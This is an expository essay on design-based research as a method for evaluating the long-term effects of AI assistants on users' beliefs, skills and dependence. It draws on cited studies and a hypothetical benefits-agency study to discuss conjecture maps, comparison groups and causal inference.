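# Design-based research as a method for evaluating how AI assistants affect people

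## The question and the main ways of answering it

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions, draft text, write code and give advice. People who adopt one often keep using it for months or years, and over that time what they believe, what they can do without it, and how hard it would be for them to stop using it may all change. Most tests of assistants measure only the quality of the answers, or of the work a person does with the assistant in a single sitting.

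Design-based research is one possible method for evaluating how AI assistants affect people. Researchers introduce an intervention, such as a new lesson or a piece of software, into a real setting and work on it with practitioners, such as the teachers, nurses or caseworkers who work there. They study what happens, revise the intervention and try it again. Each round is called a cycle. The method developed in education, and it aims both to improve the intervention and to produce a theory of how it works. The main alternatives are randomized trials, laboratory evaluations and records of everyday use.

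### Beliefs, skills and dependence

Researchers can measure a belief as a person's confidence that a statement is true. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, participants described a theory they held, an AI summarized it, and they rated their confidence in the summary from 0% (definitely false) to 100% (definitely true). They rated it again straight after the conversation. A yes-or-no question would miss a drop from 90% to 60%, because the person still leans towards the theory. A study of lasting effects would repeat the rating months later.

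A skill is what a person can do without the assistant, so the natural measure is an unassisted test. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor, then minutes later took an exam on matching problems without it. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this experiment in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*. A test of skill after months of use would have the same form but come much later. Skills need their own test because beliefs can change without a matching change in skill, as the title of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) indicates.

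Dependence is difficulty doing without the assistant, and it shows in performance, behaviour or distress when the assistant is absent. Frequent use alone is not dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an assistant, included written guidance for judging dependence that warned against confusing it with frequent or broad use. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, similarly call use problematic when a person finds it hard to regulate and it interferes with the rest of life. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), however, treated habitual use as part of dependence, so a survey that simply asks people whether they are dependent will probably pick up a good deal of heavy but harmless use.

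Taking the assistant away gives a more direct measure. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Of the two-week participants who finished the study, 81% complied fully. The other 19% are hard to interpret, since a lapse may come from need or carelessness. The researchers also paid an $80 bonus for abstaining for two weeks. They admitted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably kept out many who would have struggled most.

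Diaries can record experiences that the blocking software cannot. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users in South Korea work without language models for four days and write an entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. The entries and later interviews describe frustration, abandoned tasks and jobs put off until the study ended. Oh and colleagues interpret these as signs that people had rearranged their work around the tool, and they caution against treating them as lost skill. This caution is sound because postponing a task for four days shows that someone would rather not do it without the tool, but not that they are unable to.

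### Why months matter

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, define longitudinal effects as impacts that grow, or only appear, as people interact with an AI for longer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found such an effect when people talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Sadness at the end of conversations rose, mostly in the final week, while the appeal of the versions built to seek a relationship declined. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an effect that faded, with attitudes shifted by 12.9 percentage points just after a conversation and by 1.9 points at a median of ten months.

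An effect may also stay hidden until use becomes a habit. Psychologists treat a habit as behaviour that has become automatic, and the trials reviewed in *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) measure it with questionnaires about automaticity. A person who decides each time to open an assistant in the first week may open it automatically some months later, and only then find it hard to stop. There is little direct evidence for such a delay. Suh and colleagues went back to participants in a five-week experiment that had found no measurable rise in dependence. A year later, people's earlier motives for using AI predicted which of them had problematic use. But nobody had measured problematic use in this group before the follow-up, so we don't know when it began.

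Early ratings of a tool can be too high or too low. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that novelty can inflate them, and also describes a case in which people rated a tool as more useful once they had learned to adapt it.

Few studies last long enough to answer this. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 systems built on language models, from papers published between 2022 and 2024, and found only two whose developers had released them and studied their real-world use, one for three days and the other for more than six months. It uses the label "long-term" for anything that lasts days or more, so the label alone doesn't show that a study was long enough.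 Even trials of emotional support, which is meant to bring lasting benefit, rarely follow people for long. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials, most with no follow-up beyond eight weeks, that found short-term relief of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect.

### Compared with what?

A person's beliefs or skills may change over six months with an assistant for other reasons, since people also learn, forget, tire and follow the news. The assistant's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the assistant or with a different one. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), for example, 992 people received five days of relationship advice from chatbots, some personalized and some not. Several attitudes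 shifted in every group, including the one with no personalization. Without that group, the researchers could have credited personalization with changes that came from repeated use.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues build their framework of "residual human states" on this point. A residual state is what a person carries forward after a history of interaction with AI, and it may include competence, judgment, reliance, bias and a sense of control. Call the history of interest Γ and the alternative history Γᶜ. The effect at time τ after the interaction ends is then

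$$\Delta X(\tau) = X_\tau(\Gamma) - X_\tau(\Gamma^c)$$

where X is the person's state. The alternative need not be free of AI. It could be the same assistant with a rule that users must attempt an answer first.

The formula separates an assistant's present contribution from its residual effect. Suppose a caseworker who has used an assistant for six months writes reports that score 80 with it and 60 without it. The 20-point gap is the assistant's present contribution. Scoring lower without the assistant is not in itself a sign of damage, just as doing arithmetic more slowly without a calculator is not. The residual effect is the caseworker's unaided score of 60 minus the unaided score they would have had if they had spent the six months differently. If that score would also have been 60, the effect is zero. If six months of unaided writing would have brought it to 70, the effect is minus 10,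 even if the caseworker has improved since the start.

The comparison group can also change after the interaction ends. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology. Right after a corrective AI conversation, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than after a neutral AI conversation. Two months later the difference was 20.8 points. Only about 6 points of that 15.8-point reduction came from the corrected group slipping back towards the misconception. The rest, some 62%, came from a fall in belief in the neutral group. Part of that fall may be a statistical artefact, because the study picked each person's most strongly held misconception and extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle.

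The formula is ordinary causal inference, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not get around the fact that nobody can observe the same caseworker under both conditions. A study can only estimate the average difference between groups, and only if the groups were alike to begin with.

### Terms for reading the evidence

Randomized trials assign people to conditions by chance, which is the standard way to make groups alike. *Why intention-to-treat matters* explains that this balances the groups on both known and unknown characteristics, so researchers can attribute later differences to the condition.

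Researchers often express those differences in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores between people, so that results from different scales can be compared. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or about half a point.

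The figure of 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not people received what the researchers intended. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* calls this the impact of the offer, as distinct from the impact of taking part. In the persuasion trial, 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never had a conversation that touched on basic income. If the chatbot had no effect on them, its average effect on the other 60% was about 0.057 SD. Dropping the unexposed people from the analysis would be a mistake because people who chat about economics differ from those who don't, so the comparison would lose the balance created by random assignment.

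What people report can differ from what they do. Two weeks after the abstinence experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the others, but the usage data that some participants shared showed no detectable difference between the groups. Ma and colleagues found that eight of the 25 papers with numerical results on real-world usefulness relied entirely on users' ratings. Researchers usually have to rely on self-report to measure loneliness or distress, but they can test skill directly, which gives better evidence than people's opinions of their own ability.

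Researchers also have to trade realism against control. The researchers arranged the open conversation about basic income, whereas the covert chatbot needed a suitable moment to arise in ordinary use. The first result shows how persuasive such a conversation is once it happens. The second is much closer to what a company could achieve by changing its product, although even in that study the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

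### Four approaches, and a comparison of three

Design-based research puts realism first. People use the assistant in a working classroom, clinic or office, and researchers and practitioners change it as they learn how people use it. A randomized trial gives up some of that flexibility for a fair comparison, usually by keeping each version of the assistant fixed while the trial runs. Laboratory evaluation allows still more control. People do a set task under conditions the researchers choose, often for an hour or less, or a language model simulates the user. Usage records, also called telemetry, are the logs that a deployed product collects. They cover vast numbers of people in ordinary life, but usually contain nothing about what those people believe or can do after they stop using the product.

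Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of gathering evidence over long periods.

| Approach | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | Isolate the effect of a particular behaviour of the assistant; pair conversations with tested questionnaires | People drop out; people act differently when they know researchers are watching; most last only weeks |
| Field studies | Capture ordinary use across many tasks and kinds of people | Cannot establish cause; companies hold most of the data; conversations may expose private matters |
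| User simulations | Put nobody at risk; can explore harms that have not yet appeared | Become unrealistic over long periods; reproduce stereotypes; cannot reveal risks absent from the model's training data |

Mitchell and colleagues' three categories do not include iterative studies with practitioners. The closest is the field study, which includes diary studies and log analysis, but there the researchers observe an assistant without redesigning it in response to what they find. Mitchell and colleagues set out to describe the main frameworks already in use, so leaving out design-based research is hardly a judgment against it. Their objection to field studies still applies, though, because a design-based study that follows one group through successive versions of an assistant has no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise, unless the researchers include one.

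## How a design-based study is carried out

The method dates from 1992, when Ann Brown and Allan Collins each published an article on what they called "design experiments". In *Design Experiments* (1992), Brown modelled the procedures on design sciences such as aeronautics. Collins made the same comparison, arguing that education researchers could study how different classroom designs affect learning, just as engineers study how different aircraft designs affect lift and drag.

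Brown came to design-based research from experimental psychology. Collins, Joseph and Bielaczyc (2004), in *Design Research*, begin their account of Brown's classroom work with reciprocal teaching, a technique in which children question, clarify, summarize and predict as they read. Children made large gains in comprehension both individually in the laboratory and in classroom groups, where they took turns as the teacher. But the classroom discussions stayed shallow because pupils talked only about the text they were reading. The laboratory work had not shown how to get a class to build up knowledge of a subject. Brown thought laboratory studies left out much of what decides whether a design succeeds and ended too soon to reveal its main effects.

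Brown also could not change one thing at a time, as a laboratory psychologist would. In a Japanese summary of the 1992 article, Nakahara explains that curriculum, equipment and technology depend on one another in a classroom, so changing one affects the rest. Testing every combination would take an unmanageable number of experiments. Brown also kept working in the laboratory, and used findings from each setting to guide work in the other.

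In 2003 the journal *Educational Researcher* published a theme issue on the approach. In that issue, the Design-Based Research Collective argued in *Design-Based Research* (2003) that a design embodies specific claims about teaching and learning, so studying it in use can improve the theory as well as the product. Cobb, Confrey and colleagues identified five features of the method in *Design Experiments in Educational Research* (2003). First, researchers aim to develop a theory of how people learn and what supports that learning. Second, they intervene to create something new instead of studying what already exists. Third, they state conjectures that the evidence could refute. Fourth, they revise the design in repeated cycles. Fifth, the theory has to be specific enough to guide the next design. For example, the claim that people keep more of a skill if they commit to an answer before seeing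 an AI assistant's would help a designer decide what to build, while "friction preserves skill" would be too vague.

### One cycle, step by step

A cycle begins when researchers and practitioners agree on a problem. Campanella and Penuel (2021), in *Design-Based Research in Educational Settings*, say the method suits questions that begin "How can...?", and recommend a randomized experiment when the main question is whether something works. Practitioners should have a real say at this stage, but *Exploring the Challenges and Potentials of Working Design-Based in Educational Research*, a Danish dissertation, found that in half of the intervention studies it reviewed, they only carried out designs that the researchers had already developed.

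The team next works out what people can already do and what they should be able to do by the end. If there is little earlier research, this may require a pilot study. The team then draws a conjecture map. *Conjecture Mapping* (Sandoval, 2014) proposed this technique partly in response to a critic's complaint that design-based research lacked a clear logic for reasoning from its data. The map starts from a general idea about how to support learning. It lists the features that put this idea into practice, the behaviour those features should produce, and the outcomes that should follow from the behaviour. Sandoval calls the behaviour a "mediating process" and compares it to the lift that an aircraft's design must generate for the aircraft to fly.

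The team then builds the intervention, which may mean changing a routine more than making a product. In Sandoval's project on scientific argument in elementary schools, the classes kept their science kits and the team redesigned how children worked with them. When a team builds software, Easterday, Rees Lewis and Gerber recommend in *Design-Based Research Process* that it test rough prototypes early, because people are poor at predicting what will work in a setting as complicated as a school.

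Practitioners now use the intervention in their ordinary work. No design can specify everything, so they make many decisions themselves, and what they do may differ a good deal from the plan. Brown and her colleague Joseph Campione used the term "lethal mutations" for changes that defeat the purpose of a design. Researchers stay closely involved and meet regularly with the team to interpret what has happened and plan what comes next.

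Meanwhile, the team records the enactment. Cobb and colleagues suggest recording meetings and keeping a log of each conjecture with the evidence for and against it, alongside video, interviews, tests and samples of people's work. Computer logs help, but they can mislead. Svihla (2014) points out in *Advances in Design-Based Research* that a long stretch on one screen might mean that a student was reading carefully, had wandered off or was talking to the teacher. Logs work better for narrow questions. Svihla's team worried that a new step in a science unit would encourage guessing, but the logs showed that most students had instead gone back to an earlier step for information.

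The team analyses its data twice. During the cycle it makes quick judgments so that it can fix problems for the people taking part. Afterwards it works through the whole record to explain what happened, and states what it counted as evidence. The volume of material makes this hard. Brown wrote of having "no room to store all the data, let alone time to score it", and worried about picking out the episodes that supported a favoured theory. Nakahara reports that, as a safeguard, Brown asked observers, teachers and even children to note down interesting events as they happened.

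The last step is to revise the design. In Brown and Campione's biology classrooms, pupils researched different parts of a topic and taught one another. Their work showed that many had misunderstood evolution, so the researchers added hands-on experiments and lessons from experts. They dropped the experiments because these fitted badly with the pupils' other research. Later the pupils pointed out that groups shared their findings only at the end, and suggested sessions for sharing them along the way. These sessions became a permanent part of the design.

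### What is fixed and what may change

Cobb and colleagues expect a team to settle its theoretical purpose, learning goals, assumed starting point and main conjectures before the study starts. The team should also say which parts of the setting it is investigating and which it is treating as background. The materials, tasks, detailed conjectures and data collection methods can all change once the study is under way. Sandoval accepts that researchers may even change which outcomes they want.

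That much freedom suits a team working out how to teach something new, but it would cause trouble in an evaluation of an AI assistant. If researchers rewrite the skill test between cycles, a higher score may only mean the new test is easier. A team that wants to follow skill or dependence over months should keep the same outcome measures throughout. It should also record which version of the assistant each person had and when, including any updates by the model's supplier.

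### Conjectures about design and conjectures about theory

Sandoval distinguishes two kinds of claim that researchers often treat as one. A design conjecture has the form "if people do this activity with these tools, this behaviour will emerge". A theoretical conjecture has the form "if this behaviour occurs, it will lead to this outcome".

A design conjecture fails when people use the intervention but the expected behaviour does not appear. The theory remains untested, and the team should change the design. A theoretical conjecture fails when the behaviour appears but the expected outcome does not follow. If the outcome measure was sound, more work on the design will not help, because the design already produces the behaviour. If the outcome improves without the behaviour appearing, the intervention may still have helped, but not in the way the map describes.

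In Sandoval's project on scientific argument, a design conjecture partly failed. The team expected that children who investigated questions together, and reflected on how they knew things, would start to support their claims with data and ask each other for reasons. The researchers compared recordings from two teachers' classrooms and found more productive arguments where the discussion aimed at consensus. They concluded that group work alone was not enough, and added norms of discussion to the map as something to design. Two classrooms differ in many ways, so this comparison is better evidence about what to try next than about what caused the difference. The team also could not test its theoretical conjectures at first, because it had no clear way to measure skill in argument and took about a year to develop one.

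### Six cycles of one study

Svihla describes a longer project with six cycles. The team built computer-based cases in which students took on a professional role and advised virtual clients. The team originally aimed to assess high-school biology students while they learned, in a form that a whole US state could use.

| Cycle | Students | Main findings | What the team decided to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
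| 1 | 34 at a rural high school | Learned genetics and saw its relevance, but the case was too open-ended for assessment on a large scale | Add more guidance and multiple-choice questions |
| 2 | 24 at a rural high school | Learned genetics, but did not understand their role as interns | Explain the internship |
| 3 | 48 at an affluent suburban high school | Those who rushed from the problem to searching for information struggled; the teacher was unsure how to use the case | Ask for students' own ideas first, make the case less linear and involve teachers in design |
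| 4 | 15 nutrition undergraduates | Learned and retained content; branching stories were a burden for the instructor to write | Replace branches with short optional loops |
| 5 | 14 nutrition graduate students | Learned and retained content; the instructor could design and teach with the case | Write more cases |
| 6 | 25 nutrition undergraduates | Learned and retained content; the instructor's teaching became more student-centred | Look for easier ways to write branching stories |

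Students learned in every cycle, so test scores alone would have given the team little reason to change anything. The team based most of its revisions on watching how students and teachers used the cases. One revision responded to a behavior that is also relevant to AI assistants. Some students in the third cycle looked for information before they had thought about the problem, so the team started asking students for their own ideas first.

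The project's purpose also changed. After the third cycle it moved to a university nutrition programme, where instructors designed cases themselves and eventually used them in place of lectures. The subject, the students' age and the instructors' role all changed at once, so the results cannot show how much any one revision contributed, but they suggest that the basic idea works in different settings. Svihla concludes from all six cycles that students consistently learned by advising virtual clients, provided they understood the role they were playing. University students also found it worthwhile to compare their own answers with an expert's.

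### A conjecture map for an AI assistant

In a hypothetical study, a government agency gives an AI assistant to 240 caseworkers in 24 offices for nine months. The caseworkers decide whether people qualify for benefits. The assistant reads each claim and drafts a decision, but caseworkers must write their own draft before they can see it. This requirement is based on the idea that people keep a skill by using it and learn from seeing where their answer differs from someone else's.

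Before building anything, the researchers would have to agree on the problem with the caseworkers, who may care more about the backlog of claims than about losing skill. Writing a draft takes time they could spend on that backlog. If the researchers ignore this, caseworkers will probably type a few words just to unlock the assistant's answer, which would be what Brown and Campione call a lethal mutation.

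In the conjecture map, the feature is drafting first and the intended behaviour is comparing the two drafts. The outcomes are accuracy on an unassisted test, calibrated trust and the ability to keep working when the assistant is down. Calibrated trust means accepting the assistant's decisions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. The first link in the table is a design conjecture and the other three are theoretical conjectures. To test the theoretical conjectures, the researchers need a comparison group of caseworkers whose assistant shows its decision straight away.

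| Link | How to test it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting first leads caseworkers to compare the two decisions | Saved drafts, usage records and observation in offices | Caseworkers write token drafts, or write real ones and then accept the assistant's decision without checking the differences |
| Comparing improves unassisted accuracy | Closed claims with known correct decisions, judged without the assistant | Caseworkers compare regularly but are no more accurate than the comparison group |
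| Comparing produces calibrated trust | Practice claims on which the assistant is sometimes wrong | Caseworkers compare regularly but are no better than the comparison group at telling right decisions from wrong ones |
| Comparing helps caseworkers through an outage | Planned days without the assistant | Caseworkers compare regularly but complete no more claims correctly than the comparison group |

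A finding of "no difference" counts against a link only if the study is large enough to detect a difference that would matter.

The trust test needs to include both right and wrong decisions by the assistant. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 20 of 100 practice claims. A caseworker who rejects 15 of the 20 wrong decisions and only 4 of the 80 right ones has well-calibrated trust. Another who rejects the same 15 but also 60 of the right ones is rejecting three-quarters of each kind, and hasn't learned to tell them apart. A test with only wrong decisions would give both caseworkers the same score.

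In the outage test, caseworkers could put claims off until the assistant is back, as people in the diary study by Oh and colleagues did with some of their tasks. The researchers should therefore include claims due that day, and count errors as well as completed claims.

Unassisted accuracy might also improve among caseworkers who write careful drafts and never look closely at the assistant's. That would suggest that the improvement came from the practice of drafting, and the team would need to redraw the map. It could then try a version that asks for a draft on only some claims, which would save time.

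The researchers can check the first link within weeks, but checking the links to skill and trust takes months. It would make sense to use short early cycles to get caseworkers comparing the drafts, then keep the design unchanged long enough to measure the outcomes.

### Extending the method to whole organizations

An assistant may fail because of how an office runs, and redesigning the assistant would not fix that. Design-based implementation research applies the same cycles to the organization around an intervention. In *Design-Based Implementation Research*, Fishman, Penuel and colleagues present it as a way for researchers and practitioners to jointly design interventions that are effective and can last. Researchers study both how the organization carries out the intervention and what people learn from it, and they try to leave the organization able to continue the work without them.

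In one project that Svihla describes, researchers spent four years with four school districts that wanted to improve mathematics teaching. In each cycle they recorded what the districts intended to do and what they actually did, then recommended changes. School leaders had been receiving general training in how to give teachers feedback. The researchers found that these leaders could not tell good mathematics teaching from poor, and recommended training in the subject itself.

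At the benefits agency, researchers might find that supervisors cannot tell a careful comparison from a hasty one, or that targets for closing claims leave no time to compare. The agency would then have to change its training or its targets. Covering more offices also makes close observation harder, as Sandoval notes of any study that adds sites. With 24 offices, the researchers could collect test scores and usage records everywhere but observe in only a few, chosen because they differ in workload and experience.

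## Whether a design-based study can show cause

Suppose the agency's 240 caseworkers take an unassisted test before they get the assistant and another at the end of the nine-month cycle, and their average accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. The researchers have saved drafts, recordings from a few offices and a conjecture map in which they predicted the rise. The agency's director asks whether the assistant caused the rise. Education researchers argued over this kind of question in 2003 and 2004, when several journals devoted special issues to design-based research, and they have not fully settled it.

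### Narratives and the missing "grammar"

*On the science of education design studies* (Shavelson, Phillips and colleagues, 2003) holds design studies to the same standard as any other science. Researchers must give adequate warrants for their claims, meaning reasons why the evidence supports the conclusion. This is hard when many things vary at once, at several levels, and the researchers are themselves intervening. Many design studies also justify their findings with a narrative of what happened, but the narrative form does not guarantee that the account is true.

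An account can also be accurate in every detail and still suggest the wrong cause. An observer might truthfully report that an office received the assistant in March, that caseworkers were arguing about its decisions by April, and that their accuracy had risen by the autumn. If the agency also simplified its eligibility rules in May, the simpler rules may explain the whole improvement.

Kelly complained more broadly in *Design research in education: Yes, but is it methodological?* (2004) that the method had no "argumentative grammar". Sandoval quotes Kelly's definition of this as the logic that guides a method's use and "supports reasoning about its data". Randomized trials have such a grammar, so anyone who understands why random assignment makes groups alike can follow a trial's argument, whatever its subject. *Why are there so many references to DBR not being accepted?* (2010), a blogger's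 notes on Kelly's article, lists more specific doubts about whether researchers can tell which cause produced which effect when many outcomes change together and nothing is held constant, and how far they can generalize from a few pupils whom they have been prompting themselves. Kelly did value the method as a source of good hypotheses that stricter studies could test later.

Sandoval's reply rests on the view that researchers can observe a causal process directly. This differs from the view usually credited to David Hume, that nobody sees one thing cause another and we infer causes from events that regularly occur together. For example, a recording might show a caseworker noticing that the assistant left a student grant out of a claimant's income, looking up the rule and correcting their own draft. If the same caseworker handles a grant correctly without the assistant a month later, that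 is good evidence that comparing drafts taught this one person this one rule, which a test score alone could not have shown.

Process evidence is weaker when researchers use it to explain an average. Suppose 160 of the caseworkers regularly compare the two drafts and 80 rarely do.

| Caseworkers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 who regularly compare | 72% | 80% | 8 points |
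| 80 who rarely compare | 66% | 74% | 8 points |
| All 240 | 70% | 78% | 8 points |

Those who compare are 6 points ahead at the end of the cycle, as the conjecture map predicts, but they were also 6 points ahead at the start. Both groups improved equally. Careful people probably compare more and make fewer mistakes. Even if those who compare had improved more, the researchers would have to consider whether careful people also learn faster.

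Fixing conjectures in advance addresses another part of the problem, because a team that has written down its predictions cannot invent a story afterwards to fit the data. Sandoval also thinks conjecture maps supply some of the grammar that Kelly wanted. Readers can check whether any study specified the behaviour it expected, tied that behaviour to particular features of the design and the outcomes to the behaviour, and justified its methods for tracing each link. Sandoval claims only a partial answer to Kelly, and adds that following the grammar of a randomized trial doesn't guarantee good research either. Conjecture maps still don't supply a counterfactual, since simpler eligibility rules would also make the prediction of higher accuracy come true.

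Sandoval has a better answer to Phillips and Dolle, who argued in 2006 that a study cannot evaluate a design and test a theory at the same time. Sandoval points out that a project is a series of studies, so some can test whether the design produces the behaviour and others can test whether the behaviour produces the outcome.

Researchers still have no common grammar, or structure of argument, for design-based studies. Brase (2024), in *Knowledge generation between design, data and theory*, analysed 27 articles from a specialist journal and found no uniform structure. Authors often defended their conclusions by pointing to variation, repeated cycles, cooperation with practitioners and the use of several kinds of data. Brase also lists five possible grammars that Bakker set out in 2018. One is proof of principle, which holds that something is possible if a design achieves it once. Another is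 to change little in each cycle, which leaves fewer explanations for a change in the results. However, small changes only narrow down the causes inside the design, and the results could still be affected by something outside it, such as the agency changing its rules in the same month.

### Over-collected data and designs that never fail

Dede complained in 2004 that some researchers recorded everything near the phenomenon they were studying when they needed "only the first five percent or so of the data collected" (quoted in Easterday, Rees Lewis and Gerber, 2016, *The logic of the theoretical and practical products of design research*). Collecting so much data is wasteful, and it also adds to the risk, which worried Brown, that researchers will pick out the episodes that suit a theory.

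As a remedy, Easterday and colleagues proposed in *The logic of design research* (2017) that each cycle test one part of the design with a few core measures, and that the team collect more data only if the design passes. This suits the early cycles at the agency, where a week of saved drafts would show whether caseworkers were writing real drafts. It suits slow effects less well, because a team cannot go back in the ninth month to collect data it ignored in the first. Hoadley and Campos (2022), in *Design-based research: What it is and why it matters to studying online learning*, recommend broad data collection so that researchers can check their assumptions and reanalyse earlier material. Testing everyone but observing in only a few offices is a sensible compromise.

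Dede also complained about theories too vague to be wrong, comparing them to an engineer's "design" that consisted of a promise to follow Newton's laws. A team with such a theory can blame every failure on the people who carried out the design.

Sometimes a design fails because of how people carry it out. *The Growing Utilization of Design-Based Research* (Dede, 2005) gives the example of antibiotics, a powerful treatment that does not work if a patient takes all the pills at once. Dede then considers a classroom technology that works only when teachers have had a lot of training. The team could change the design so that teachers need less training, or make training part of the design. It could also abandon the design if most teachers are unlikely to reach the necessary skill level in the foreseeable future. Dede calls the choice difficult and offers no threshold for making it.

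A conjecture map helps to tell a failed design from a wrong theory, but it doesn't limit how often a team may redesign and try again. The agency's researchers could set a limit in advance, for instance by agreeing to drop the drafting requirement if fewer than half the caseworkers write real drafts after two redesigns. Any such figure is somewhat arbitrary, but it would be hard to change unnoticed once the results were in.

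### Designers who judge their own design

The people who analyse a design-based study have usually also built the intervention and want it to work. Experimenters try to limit this kind of bias with blinding, or keeping people from knowing who is in which condition. Hoadley and Campos instead call the designers' agenda "a positive force rather than a threat to validity". Designers know what each feature is for, so they can notice when a study is not testing what they meant it to test. For example, if half the drafts written by caseworkers at the agency said only "see file", an outside evaluator might still report that every caseworker had completed the drafting step, whereas a designer would open the drafts and see the problem.

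This is a good reason to have designers interpret how people use an intervention, but a poor reason to have them judge whether it succeeded, since anyone who has worked on an assistant for two years has a reason to read a borderline answer generously. The agency could have someone outside the team score the tests without knowing which office or cycle each answer came from, and the designers would lose none of their inside knowledge. Blind scoring would not stop the designers from influencing the caseworkers through their visits and enthusiasm.

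Hoadley and Campos write that causal claims must stay tentative and can grow stronger only as further cycles and evidence rule out other interpretations. They do not claim that the designers' knowledge is enough to establish cause.

### What else could fill the eight points

Replication across sites is the usual way to rule out some alternative explanations. Sandoval suggests moving a design to new settings of about the same size, chosen to show how local conditions alter the result. If accuracy rises by about 8 points in all 24 offices, one gifted supervisor cannot be the reason, but something that affected every office could be. In the project with virtual clients, for example, students learned in all six cycles, but Svihla reports no comparison classes, so the students might have learned as much from ordinary lessons.

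At the agency, several things other than the assistant could have raised scores everywhere:

- **Practice.** Caseworkers have nine more months of experience, and they have seen the format of the test before.
- **Season.** People may do better on a test in a quiet month than during the rush after a change in the rules.
- **Staff turnover.** If 40 caseworkers who averaged 60% had left before the second test, the average of the other 200 would have been 72% without anyone improving. Comparing only people who took both tests avoids this error, but the result then applies only to those who stay.
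- **Attention from researchers.** People who know that someone is studying their accuracy may check the rules more often.

Now suppose the agency also tests caseworkers in 24 offices that do not have the assistant, and their accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. The usual calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one rise from the other:

$$(78 - 70) - (76 - 70) = 2$$

The assistant accounts for only 2 of the 8 points, and only if both groups would have risen by the same amount without it. If the offices with the assistant would have risen by 4 points anyway, the assistant added 4, but if they would have risen by 9, it lowered their gain by 1. The second case is quite possible if the agency gave the assistant first to offices whose managers volunteered, since keen managers may also run better training. The researchers could test both groups several times before the assistant arrives.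 Similar trends in that period would make it more believable that the groups would have kept rising together, although they could still diverge later.

The comparison also doesn't control for the researchers' attention, because they meet regularly with the offices that have the assistant and rarely visit the others. Visiting both equally would not fully solve this, since the meetings in a design-based study are part of how the intervention develops. The 2-point difference is therefore the combined effect of the assistant and the researchers' involvement.

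The estimate is also subject to chance. Suppose the rise in accuracy varies between offices with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 24 offices in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 2-point estimate runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 points. The results would be consistent with no effect, or with an effect twice as large as the estimate.

The answer also depends on the comparison. Suppose that in a third group of offices the assistant shows its decision straight away, and unassisted accuracy rises only from 70% to 73%. Drafting first would then add 5 points compared with the ordinary assistant, even though the version with drafting is only 2 points better than no assistant. An agency that has already decided to buy an assistant would care more about the 5-point difference.

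*The logic of design research* gives the strictest later definition of the method, and it brings in other methods to study causal effects. Easterday and colleagues describe design research as a process that can include interviews, case studies or experiments, depending on the stage of the project. Quick, cheap tests come first, because a randomized trial of an early version would probably waste money on a bad design. The National Research Council had likewise said in *Scientific Research in Education* (2002) that when little is known about an area, research generally needs to begin with careful description. Easterday and colleagues accept that the quick tests may give weaker evidence than a randomized trial, and that researchers who never move past building theories and new designs are unlikely to have strong evidence that an intervention works. This largely concedes Shavelson's objection.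 A design-based project can produce good evidence about the size of an effect if it includes a study that would provide such evidence on its own.

### When the model changes during the study

Unlike a lesson plan, which stays the same until someone rewrites it, an AI assistant may change because its supplier has replaced the underlying model, perhaps without the researchers noticing. This can also happen in a randomized trial, for example if an AI tutor changes partway through, but the problem is worse in a design-based study, which relies on comparing one version with the next. If the researchers redesign the drafting screen between cycles and the supplier changes the model in the same month, any change in the results combines the effects of both.

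Hoadley and Campos describe a similar problem in research on online learning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the video-calling service Zoom added features while its users were developing new habits and etiquette. They also recall the many studies in the late twentieth century of whether multimedia helped people learn. The results were inconsistent, partly because the tools and learners' expectations kept changing, and partly because ordinary teaching came to include multimedia, which made it unclear what a control group should be. The agency's comparison offices could likewise stop being a clear control group if caseworkers there start using a chatbot on their phones.

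A better model may not improve caseworkers' skills. It might explain its decisions more clearly, so that caseworkers learn more from comparing drafts, or it might be right so often that they stop looking for differences. It may also make different mistakes, so a caseworker who learned to distrust the old model on housing costs might distrust the new one for no reason.

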